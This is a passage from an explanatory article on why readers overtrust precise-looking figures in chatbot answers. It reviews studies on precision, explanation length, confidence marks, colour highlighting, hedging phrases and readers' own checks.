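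People also take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two 2014 experiments on this by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers who saw answers to geography questions rated people who gave answers such as 20.85 miles as more confident than people who gave answers such as 21 miles. The other imitated the television game *The Price Is Right*. According to the association's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants estimated price ranges for three objects with the help of audience suggestions, then chose audience members to advise them on later prices. They tended to choose people who had suggested amounts like $63 over people who had suggested amounts like $60.

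### Why precision is informative in people

It is reasonable to choose the adviser who said $63, because people tend to be more precise when they know more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures were more accurate, and that precision added information beyond people's stated confidence.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. For each question, the students could mark an interval on one of several scales, from very coarse to exact. The coarsest scale covered every possible answer. On the other scales, the intervals contained the truth between 37% and 56% of the time, and wide intervals were not clearly more likely to contain it than narrow ones. If the students had used the finest scale for every question, they would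 have been right only 5% of the time, so they were choosing wider intervals when they knew less.

To compare errors across questions, Yaniv and Foster divide the size of an error by the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = |t − m| / g

The true value was more than ten interval widths from the middle of the interval in only 1.8% of the students' answers. For example, someone who guesses a decade may well be wrong, but is unlikely to be off by more than a century.

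A chatbot's answer can easily exceed that ratio. Suppose the town in the earlier example really has 48,450 people. "About 48,000", read as correct to the nearest thousand, has a normalised error of 450/1,000 = 0.45. The answer 48,317, read as correct to the nearest person, has a normalised error of 133/1 = 133. The second answer is closer to the truth, but it misleads the reader much more about how far off it could be.

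The inference fails because a model usually writes every digit, even when it is guessing the last ones. Suppose a friend who knows a town's population gives the exact number nine times in ten, and a friend who doesn't know it gives an exact-looking number twice in ten. (All these proportions are invented.) If you thought your friend was as likely to know as not, hearing an exact number should raise that chance from 50% to

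0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If a chatbot writes an exact number 98% of the time in both cases, the chance becomes

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98) = 50%

so the digits have told you nothing. A reader who treats the chatbot like the friend will be too confident in every exact figure, right or wrong.

Rounding doubtful figures would restore some of the link between precision and accuracy, but readers may not welcome it. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), people ranked estimates that differed in precision. For one question, they were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, then compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". Although only the wider range contained the right answer, 90% preferred the narrower one.

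That preference is reasonable when a rough idea is enough. The middle of the narrow range is 14 away from the truth and the middle of the wide one is 16 away, so the narrow range is slightly closer as well as more informative. But someone checking a benefit payment may be better off with a wide range that includes £9.95 than with a firm £8.86. The participants also knew the right answer when they chose. Chatbot readers usually don't, so they can tell when an estimate is vague but not when a precise one is wrong.

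### Long and confident explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches readers. In the two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The 122 participants in the first experiment saw the answers with the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers took the models' own confidence from token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

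| Model and type of question | Answers that were right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between readers and the models may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the published AUROC formula gives no credit for ties. People often give two answers the same rating, so applying the formula literally would understate their AUROC.

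On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This result is less certain to hold in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly. Participants therefore saw more answers the models were unsure of than they normally would, so someone with accurate expectations of a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy in the study.

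The models in this comparison are now old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews more recent measurements and finds that models' own signals still mostly have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The models' results have therefore changed little, but readers would need to be tested again with current chatbots, whose explanations may be better or simply more persuasive.

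In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34 words. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of that ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

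A longer explanation should give readers more chances to spot a mistake, but only if they know enough to recognise one, and most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

Readers were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers had told the models which phrase to use, so the phrases were at first unrelated to whether an answer was right. They then simulated a more honest model by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions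 did not improve. Readers can evidently use an answer's tone when it carries information, but in ordinary chatbot answers it seldom does.

People whose task is to find errors can also judge answers by their appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

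### Polished answers

Forum AI claims that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. According to The Straits Times, the company found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI built its own AI grader with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics, and an Anthropic spokesperson asked to review the underlying data. An answer's style could affect such a grader's marks, so they need checking against marks from people who do not know which answers look polished.

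Even if the claim is correct, the figures in polished answers may be no less reliable than those in plain ones. A professional-looking answer is often long, and a long answer has more places for an error. If 2% of statements are wrong, and errors occur independently, an answer with ten statements contains at least one error

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of the time. For an answer with 40 statements, the chance is 55%. A reader who needs the whole answer to be right should worry more about the longer one, but a reader who wants a single figure from it has no more reason for doubt than with the shorter one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the share of individual statements that are wrong in polished and plain answers.

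### A record of correct answers

People often test a new chatbot by asking about things they already know. Suppose a reader asks for ten familiar facts, such as the speed of light and the year of the first Moon landing, gets ten right answers, and then asks for obscure ones, such as the populations of small towns. The table compares two invented chatbots that are both right on 99% of familiar facts but differ on obscure ones.

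| Test | Chance of a perfect score if 60% of obscure answers are right | Chance of a perfect score if 95% of obscure answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar facts | 90% | 90% |
| Three obscure facts | 22% | 86% |
| Ten obscure facts | 0.6% | 60% |

Readers cannot tell the two chatbots apart by testing them on familiar facts, because both are equally likely to pass the test. If they then ask ten obscure questions, the weaker chatbot will get four wrong on average, but a reader who expects it to do as well as it did on the familiar facts will expect only 0.1 errors. Ten correct answers are a small sample even for judging accuracy on familiar facts, because a chatbot that was wrong 26% of the time would still get ten out of ten about one time in 20.

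Testing a chatbot on facts the reader already knows is biased, because these tend to be facts that models have also learned. If a fact appears on thousands of pages, a reader has probably seen it and a model has probably learned it. Three obscure facts make a much better test than ten familiar ones. Readers can use facts about their own street, workplace or hobby, though a chatbot that gets these right may still be wrong about benefit rates or train fares.

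*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logical puzzles.

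For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. Readers therefore do not always extend trust from familiar facts to unrelated ones. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This is sensible, because a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence about performance on a hard one.

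People misjudged the model when questions seemed related but required different abilities. Some saw Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answer an economics question about income and saving, and became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it got wrong. Readers can make the same mistake with figures in a chatbot's answer. The year of the Refugee Convention and the weekly asylum rate belong to the same subject and may appear in the same paragraph. Seeing the correct year, 1951, may make readers more likely to believe a rate of £8.86, although only the rate is liable to change.

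Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. They estimated those expectations with a small language model trained on the survey responses. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

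The other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 under the heavier weighting, so GPT-4's last place is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. The low scores of all eight models matter more. Under that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the models got wrong, and a score near 0.38 means people were expected to give the models roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The experiment showed people only one earlier answer at a time, so it cannot measure the effect of months of use.

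### The errors people notice

YouGov, a British polling company, asked people who use AI to look up facts how often they encountered hallucinations. 23% said very or fairly often, 33% said infrequently or rarely, and 17% said they had never noticed one. Among people who use AI for facts every day, 33% noticed errors very or fairly often and 11% never did. These answers don't show how often people checked for errors, so we can't tell whether someone who never noticed one received good answers or accepted bad ones.

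In the same poll, only 14% of Britons rated their trust in chatbots as a source of facts at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 46% for television news broadcasters. People can distrust chatbots in general and still believe the particular answer in front of them, so this result need not conflict with the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found. The two studies also covered different countries and asked different questions. Like a blanket warning, general distrust does not help readers choose which figure to check.

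Some readers distrust confidence itself. In the experiments reported in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation justified certainty. Forecasters who varied their confidence from one prediction to another could also seem more expert, even if their average confidence was lower. Such readers might distrust a chatbot that stated every prediction flatly. But they may not distrust a flatly stated benefit rate or population, because these seem like figures a source could know for certain.

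Experts may spot a wrong figure because they know the right one. A benefits adviser who uses the asylum rate every week would see at once that £8.86 is wrong, however the chatbot presents it. Experts lose this advantage with figures they don't remember. Full Fact's professional checkers worked out what was wrong with Gemini's 12,210 by comparing it with published counts, not by reading the sentence closely.

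Experience can teach readers to be more careful. Survey responses collected by Vafa and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer (a predicted chance of 46%) than after a right one (32%). Oppenheimer said in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* that some research in legal psychology suggests people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and wrong. In the YouGov poll, 21% of those who often noticed hallucinations gave chatbots a trust score of 6 or more, compared with 35% of those who noticed them infrequently or never.

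In one poll, people who use AI for facts every day noticed more errors than other users but also trusted it more, and 43% of them rated their trust at 6 out of 10 or higher. This does not show that frequent use increases trust, because people who already trust chatbots may use them more. It does show that many people who notice errors keep relying on the answers, which may be reasonable if most answers are right.

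Learning from experience also requires finding out which figures were wrong. Yaniv and Foster point out that people can judge how informative an estimate is as soon as they hear it, but can judge its accuracy only once they know the true value. Readers may never learn the true values behind a chatbot's figures. Suppose a reader uses 100 figures, of which 15 are wrong, and notices one error in five. They will see three errors and conclude that the chatbot is right 97% of the time. The errors they notice will also tend to be the implausible ones, and a reader who has learned to look for those may trust a plausible figure like £8.86 even more.

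## Marking the doubtful figures

Readers seldom find out which of a chatbot's figures were wrong, so they need a warning before they decide whether to use the answer. A chatbot can hedge a doubtful figure ("maybe 48,317"), replace it with a rounder number or a range, or colour the digits. These warnings help only if they appear mostly on wrong figures and readers act on them.

### Choosing a delivery car

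Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested coloured figures directly in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). They later published a revised account, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two sport utility vehicles. The better choice had more cargo space for its length, counting all the space behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down.

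In the first experiment, 90 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, made five such choices each. Of these, 39 used a search engine built on Bing, and 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, which answered without links or sources. Four of the choices were routine. The fifth always involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made it appear to have the least space when it had the most. The wrong number was a real measurement based on the wrong definition, like the "Total" row in the Treasury accounts.

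| | Web search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the 4Runner choice | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The tool halved the time without a clear loss of accuracy on the routine choices. On the 4Runner choice, all 51 of the tool's users picked the car its answer supported, and 27 of them picked the wrong car. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although the figure was abnormally small for a large vehicle. The tool's users rated its results as reliable as the search engine's users rated theirs.

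### Red and green numbers

In the second experiment, 120 people each used the same AI tool to make three choices, and the one involving the 4Runner came last. One group saw plain text, a second saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third saw doubtful measurements in red and the rest in green.

The software coloured a measurement red if the model had given its token a probability of 50% or less. For numbers above 1, it used only the part before the decimal point, such as the "47" in 47.2. The researchers used the older GPT-3 for this experiment because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. They also tried schemes with more than two colours, which worked less well.

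| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 4Runner choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries on that choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rating of reliability, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Colours at least doubled the share of people who chose correctly, and accuracy on the routine choices stayed high in all three groups. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two coloured versions is too small to mean much, so the green may not have helped. The slightly lower ratings for the coloured versions could also be due to chance.

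The gain came mostly from people asking again. Among people who had requested the whole comparison in a single query, only 2 of the 19 who saw no colours asked a useful follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so on the second routine choice. On the 4Runner choice, 15 of 31 did, though the other 16 did not follow up. Most of the extra checking happened where it was needed, so the colours did more than make people generally suspicious.

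Marks in an ordinary chatbot would probably work less well. To control where the errors fell, the researchers put the correct measurements in the tool's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the 4Runner. The model could copy those measurements with high probability and usually had to guess when they were missing, so red was a very reliable sign of a wrong figure. Anyone who asked again was also likely to get the right answer. A reader who asks an ordinary chatbot again about a red figure may get the same mistake.

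The same colour rule would do badly on some of the earlier examples. If it were based only on the first token, "48", it would colour 48,317 green, although the last three digits were a guess. It would also colour the outdated asylum rate of £8.86 green and the current £9.95 red, because the old rate was far more common in that example's training data.

### Why highlighting did less in another test

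Bo, Wan and Anderson found much less benefit in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many items were in two photographed jars, which held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

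One group saw the advice unmarked, and another saw it with uncertain words and numbers highlighted. A third saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, telling them to verify it. The last saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column averages the other two, as if good and bad advice were equally common.

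| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| Highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% |
| Without final answer | 58% | 63% | 61% |

People who saw highlighting rejected more bad advice, but they also seem to have rejected more good advice, so their decisions hardly improved overall. Their acceptance of good advice fell from 66% to 52%, though this could be chance. For the jars, highlighting made no clear difference to how often people moved more than halfway towards the advice, but it made them less likely to adopt a helpful number outright (30% did, compared with 47% without highlighting).

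Participants also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than unmarked advice, and spent longer on it. On the logic questions, those who saw highlighting gained more confidence from wrong decisions about the advice than from right ones, even though the highlighting was meant to make them cautious.

The two studies set similar thresholds but coloured different things. Bo and colleagues used strong red for tokens with a probability below about 37% (a log probability of −1) and pink for the others below about 61% (−0.5). They coloured ordinary words as well as numbers, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements. A word can have a low probability because several others would fit equally well, so some of the red text in the logic answers may have reflected a choice of wording. Similarly, in an experiment with programmers that both papers cite, highlighting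 code that was likely to need editing was more useful than highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability.

The marks may also have been less connected to the errors in Bo and colleagues' study than in the car study. Bo and colleagues deliberately produced wrong advice, so the token probabilities need not have reflected any doubt about the conclusion. A bad argument can consist entirely of likely words. In the car study, the errors were in particular numbers, and those numbers turned red.

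Another difference is that the car buyers could ask again, while participants in the later study could not ask follow-up questions and were told not to consult other sources. A mark that means "check this" is of little use to someone who cannot check. The car study is the closer comparison for a person who reads a benefit rate and can check it with a search engine, though its marks were unusually good.

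The disclaimer's effect is harder to explain. The disclaimer was the same for good and bad advice, so it gave no information about which was which, yet it was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, and an attentive reader can find the flaw in a logic question. Rereading £8.86 would not show whether it is right. The improvement appeared only on the logic questions. The researchers made 36 such comparisons, of which one or two would look significant by chance, and this one was near the threshold. They add that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

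### Hedging words

A chatbot can hedge even in an answer that someone hears or copies into an email, because a hedge needs no special display. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and others, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, which found that such hedges reduced overreliance, although the effect depended on the exact wording.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer that followed each of several dozen phrases. The table gives a selection.

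| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated most expressions of doubt as a reason not to use the answer. Someone who is 95% sure can truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", but only 4% of people relied on an answer introduced that way. The word "maybe" could explain much of the low reliance, since nearly all the phrases with the lowest scores contain it. Small differences between phrases are also unreliable. The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" would be seven people.

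If readers treat a hedge as a reason to discard a figure, developers should make chatbots hedge sparingly. Hedging a figure such as 48,317 would lead some people to discard a number that is probably close. Hedging suits a doubtful year better, because the year of a prize or a treaty is seldom useful if it is even slightly wrong.

A percentage looks more exact than a hedge, but readers can interpret it in different ways. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who used chatbots at least weekly and showed them designs with labels such as "85% confidence". (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot.) Some participants took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had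 already checked, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The paper also cites earlier findings that people differ widely in what they understand by "very confident".

These readings call for different behaviour. If an answer with 20 figures is labelled 85%, a reader who takes that as the share of figures that are accurate will expect three errors. A reader who takes it as the chance that the whole answer is right will probably expect none. A percentage beside each figure would remove this confusion, but it wouldn't stop readers from believing that someone had already checked the figures. One interviewee suggested highlighting or bolding the parts of an answer that need checking.

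Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong dose was five times the right one. The researchers also varied how the answer was marked. The marks included a confidence level ("high" or "low", 85% or 30%), cautious wording, and icons showing sources.

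Participants who saw a high-confidence mark rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence mark rated it at 3.62, only 0.15 points lower and still on the accurate side of the scale. But participants had no decision to make and nothing to check, so the result does not contradict the car study, in which colours changed what people did next.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but in the experiment answers with percentages received the lowest trust ratings of the five kinds of mark. The differences were again small, and they disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Learning that an answer was wrong reduced trust sharply, and the total loss was greater when the mark had indicated high confidence. A company that adds marks may therefore lose more trust when its chatbot is wrong than it would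 have without them.

### Rounder numbers and ranges

Rounding shows the uncertainty in the number itself, so readers don't have to interpret a phrase like "85% confident". In the earlier example, a model asked repeatedly for a town's population gave ten different answers, ranging from 41,000 to 56,000. The table shows how many of those answers fit each of three ways of reporting the population.

| Figure in the answer | How a reader might take it | Model's answers that fit |
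|---|---|---|
| 48,317 | Exactly | 1 of 10 |
| About 48,000 | To the nearest thousand (47,500 to 48,499) | 2 of 10 |
| About 48,000 | Within 5% (45,600 to 50,400) | 5 of 10 |
| 40,000–55,000 | As written | 9 of 10 |

"About 48,000" is better than 48,317, but the reader has to guess how far off "about" allows the figure to be. A reader who takes it narrowly will still think the figure is more precise than the model's answers justify. The range makes the limits explicit, which can change a decision. Suppose a charity funds only towns with at least 50,000 people. A reader would conclude from 48,317 that the town does not qualify, and would probably conclude the same from "about 48,000". The range leaves the question open, as it should, because three of the model's ten answers were 50,000 or more.

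A range can always be made safe by making it uselessly wide, so a fair test has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. Statisticians use the interval score, which for a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time is

score = width + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the true value lies inside the range, and a lower score is better. Taking each of the ten answers in turn as the true population gives these averages:

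| Range | Average width | Average penalty for misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,500–48,500 | 1,000 | 57,000 | 58,000 |
| 40,000–55,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 17,000 |
| 0–100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Rewarding a model with this score would push it towards ranges that match its real uncertainty, much as the Brier score does for percentages.

Asking a model the same question ten times measures how much its answers vary, not how far they are from the truth. If it gives the asylum support rate as £8.86 every time, a range based on those answers is a single point that excludes the current rate of £9.95. Rounding to "about £9" excludes it too. A date such as "as of 2024" is a better mark for figures that change, and developers could add one to every benefit rate, price and population.

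Whether readers would accept ranges depends on what they want. In Yaniv and Foster's research, most people preferred a narrow estimate that was wrong to a wide one that was right. Spatharioti and colleagues expect people to be less troubled by a doubtful figure when they need only an approximate value, such as the calories in a food. A range would give those people what they need without another search.

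### False alarms and missed errors

Marks can also fail because most of them fall on correct figures. The best classifier in Obeso and colleagues' tests caught 72% of false details but also flagged 10% of correct ones. The table applies those rates to chatbots with different error rates.

| Wrong figures per 100 | Wrong figures marked | Right figures marked | Marks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
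| 15 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 44% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 93% |

The same detector therefore becomes more annoying as the chatbot improves. When 15% of figures are wrong, more than half of the marked ones are errors, but when 1% are wrong, a reader has to check about 15 marked figures to find an error. Readers may reasonably stop checking. Bo and colleagues describe how users learn to ignore unfounded warnings, which is called alarm fatigue, and suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high. Developers can also raise the threshold for marking a figure as the chatbot improves, but the detector will then miss more errors.

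False alarms do harm even when readers take them seriously. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The car study found little such harm, because a needless check took a minute or so and usually confirmed the figure. The harm would be greater for someone who can't check and leaves the figure out.

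Readers also ignore correct marks. About half of the car buyers who saw the doubtful comparison did not follow up, although the task gave them little else to do. Warren and colleagues note that people also often don't open the sources that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly provide. Their interviewees preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt beside the claim, and earlier research on fact-checking found that people engaged more with evidence presented this way.

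Marking some figures may also make the unmarked errors more believable. An unmarked figure does deserve more trust if the detector works. If 15 of 100 figures are wrong, the rates above leave 4.2 errors among the 80.7 unmarked figures, an error rate of about 5%. But marking does harm if readers treat unmarked figures as proven and stop checking them.

This matters most for careful readers. In the earlier answer with 20 figures and three errors, a reader who checks everything, at three minutes a figure, spends an hour and finds every error. Checking only the marked figures would take about 12 minutes but miss 0.84 errors on average. That is a good exchange only if each missed error costs less than

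(60 − 11.6) / 0.84 ≈ 58 minutes

For anything more serious, such as a drug dose or a benefit claim, the reader should go on checking unmarked figures too.

The car study cannot measure this false reassurance, because the figure that misled people was nearly always red. The experiment with 5,151 people gives some indirect evidence. People rated answers as more accurate when they carried a high-confidence mark, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that this effect was smaller for wrong answers. If so, green on an outdated benefit rate would reassure readers about as much as green on a correct one. Leaving reliable figures in plain text may be safer than colouring them green, especially since green brought no clear benefit to the car buyers. A direct test would compare how often readers believe the same unmarked error with and without marks on the figures around it.

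### What readers can do without marks

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. They most often searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written. They seldom compared several chatbots or asked for a confidence rating. These habits are self-reported. The car buyers, whose behaviour the researchers recorded, did far less checking without colours, though their pay did not depend on choosing correctly.

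The quickest check is to ask the question again in a fresh chat, where the first answer cannot influence the second. This check, like the repeated sampling researchers use, exposes guessed digits far more often than outdated figures.

The wording of a repeated query should change too, because the tool in the car study always gave the same response to the same query. Among people who made only one query, most of those who got the wrong answer had pasted in the question from their instructions, while most of those who got the right answer had used their own words. The 11 people who made four or more queries all received correct answers. Asking separately for the length and cargo space of two cars takes four queries. People chose their own queries, so this was not a controlled test of splitting a question into parts, but splitting is easy to try.

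Readers can also ask what a figure measures, when it was current and how the chatbot worked it out. Asking "Is that with the seats up or down?" could have exposed the 4Runner error. While designing the study, Spatharioti and colleagues noticed that asking the tool to show its work helped people spot inconsistencies and learn what range of values to expect, but they did not test this separately. In the first experiment, the tool's hidden instructions included "Show your work", and more than half of its users still chose the wrong car.

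Comparing a number with something familiar may work better. The researchers cite earlier findings that people spot more numerical errors when given such a comparison. A vehicle about 16 feet long should hold far more than 16 cubic feet with its seats down, so a reader who pictured a 16-cubic-foot box might have noticed the mistake. Like any plausibility check, the comparison catches only large errors.

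Looking the figure up elsewhere takes longer but protects against more kinds of error. In the first car experiment, web search took 1.8 minutes longer per choice and raised accuracy on the 4Runner choice by 46 percentage points. If a reader knew that a question was of this kind, searching would be worthwhile whenever a wrong choice cost more than

1.8 / 0.46 ≈ 3.9 minutes

If only one question in ten were like this, and the two methods were equally accurate on the rest, the threshold would rise to 39 minutes. A reader would then be right to accept the chatbot's answer on small matters and to search before buying a car.

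A reader with time for only a few searches can start with facts that change, such as benefit rates and prices. Checking only those would have missed the error in the cargo space of a 2020 car, which is fixed. Figures that depend on a definition therefore need checking too, such as balances that may or may not include certain accounts, and rates that differ between regions. The table compares these checks on three errors from the earlier examples.

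| Check | Guessed digits (48,317) | Outdated rate (£8.86) | Wrong definition (4Runner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a fresh chat | Usually exposes it | Seldom | Sometimes, if reworded |
| Ask for the date and definition | Seldom | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Compare with something familiar | No | No | Sometimes |
| Look up changing facts first | Yes | Yes, if the page is current | No |
| Look up figures with several definitions | Only if populations count | Only if the rate has variants | Yes, if the page states which it uses |
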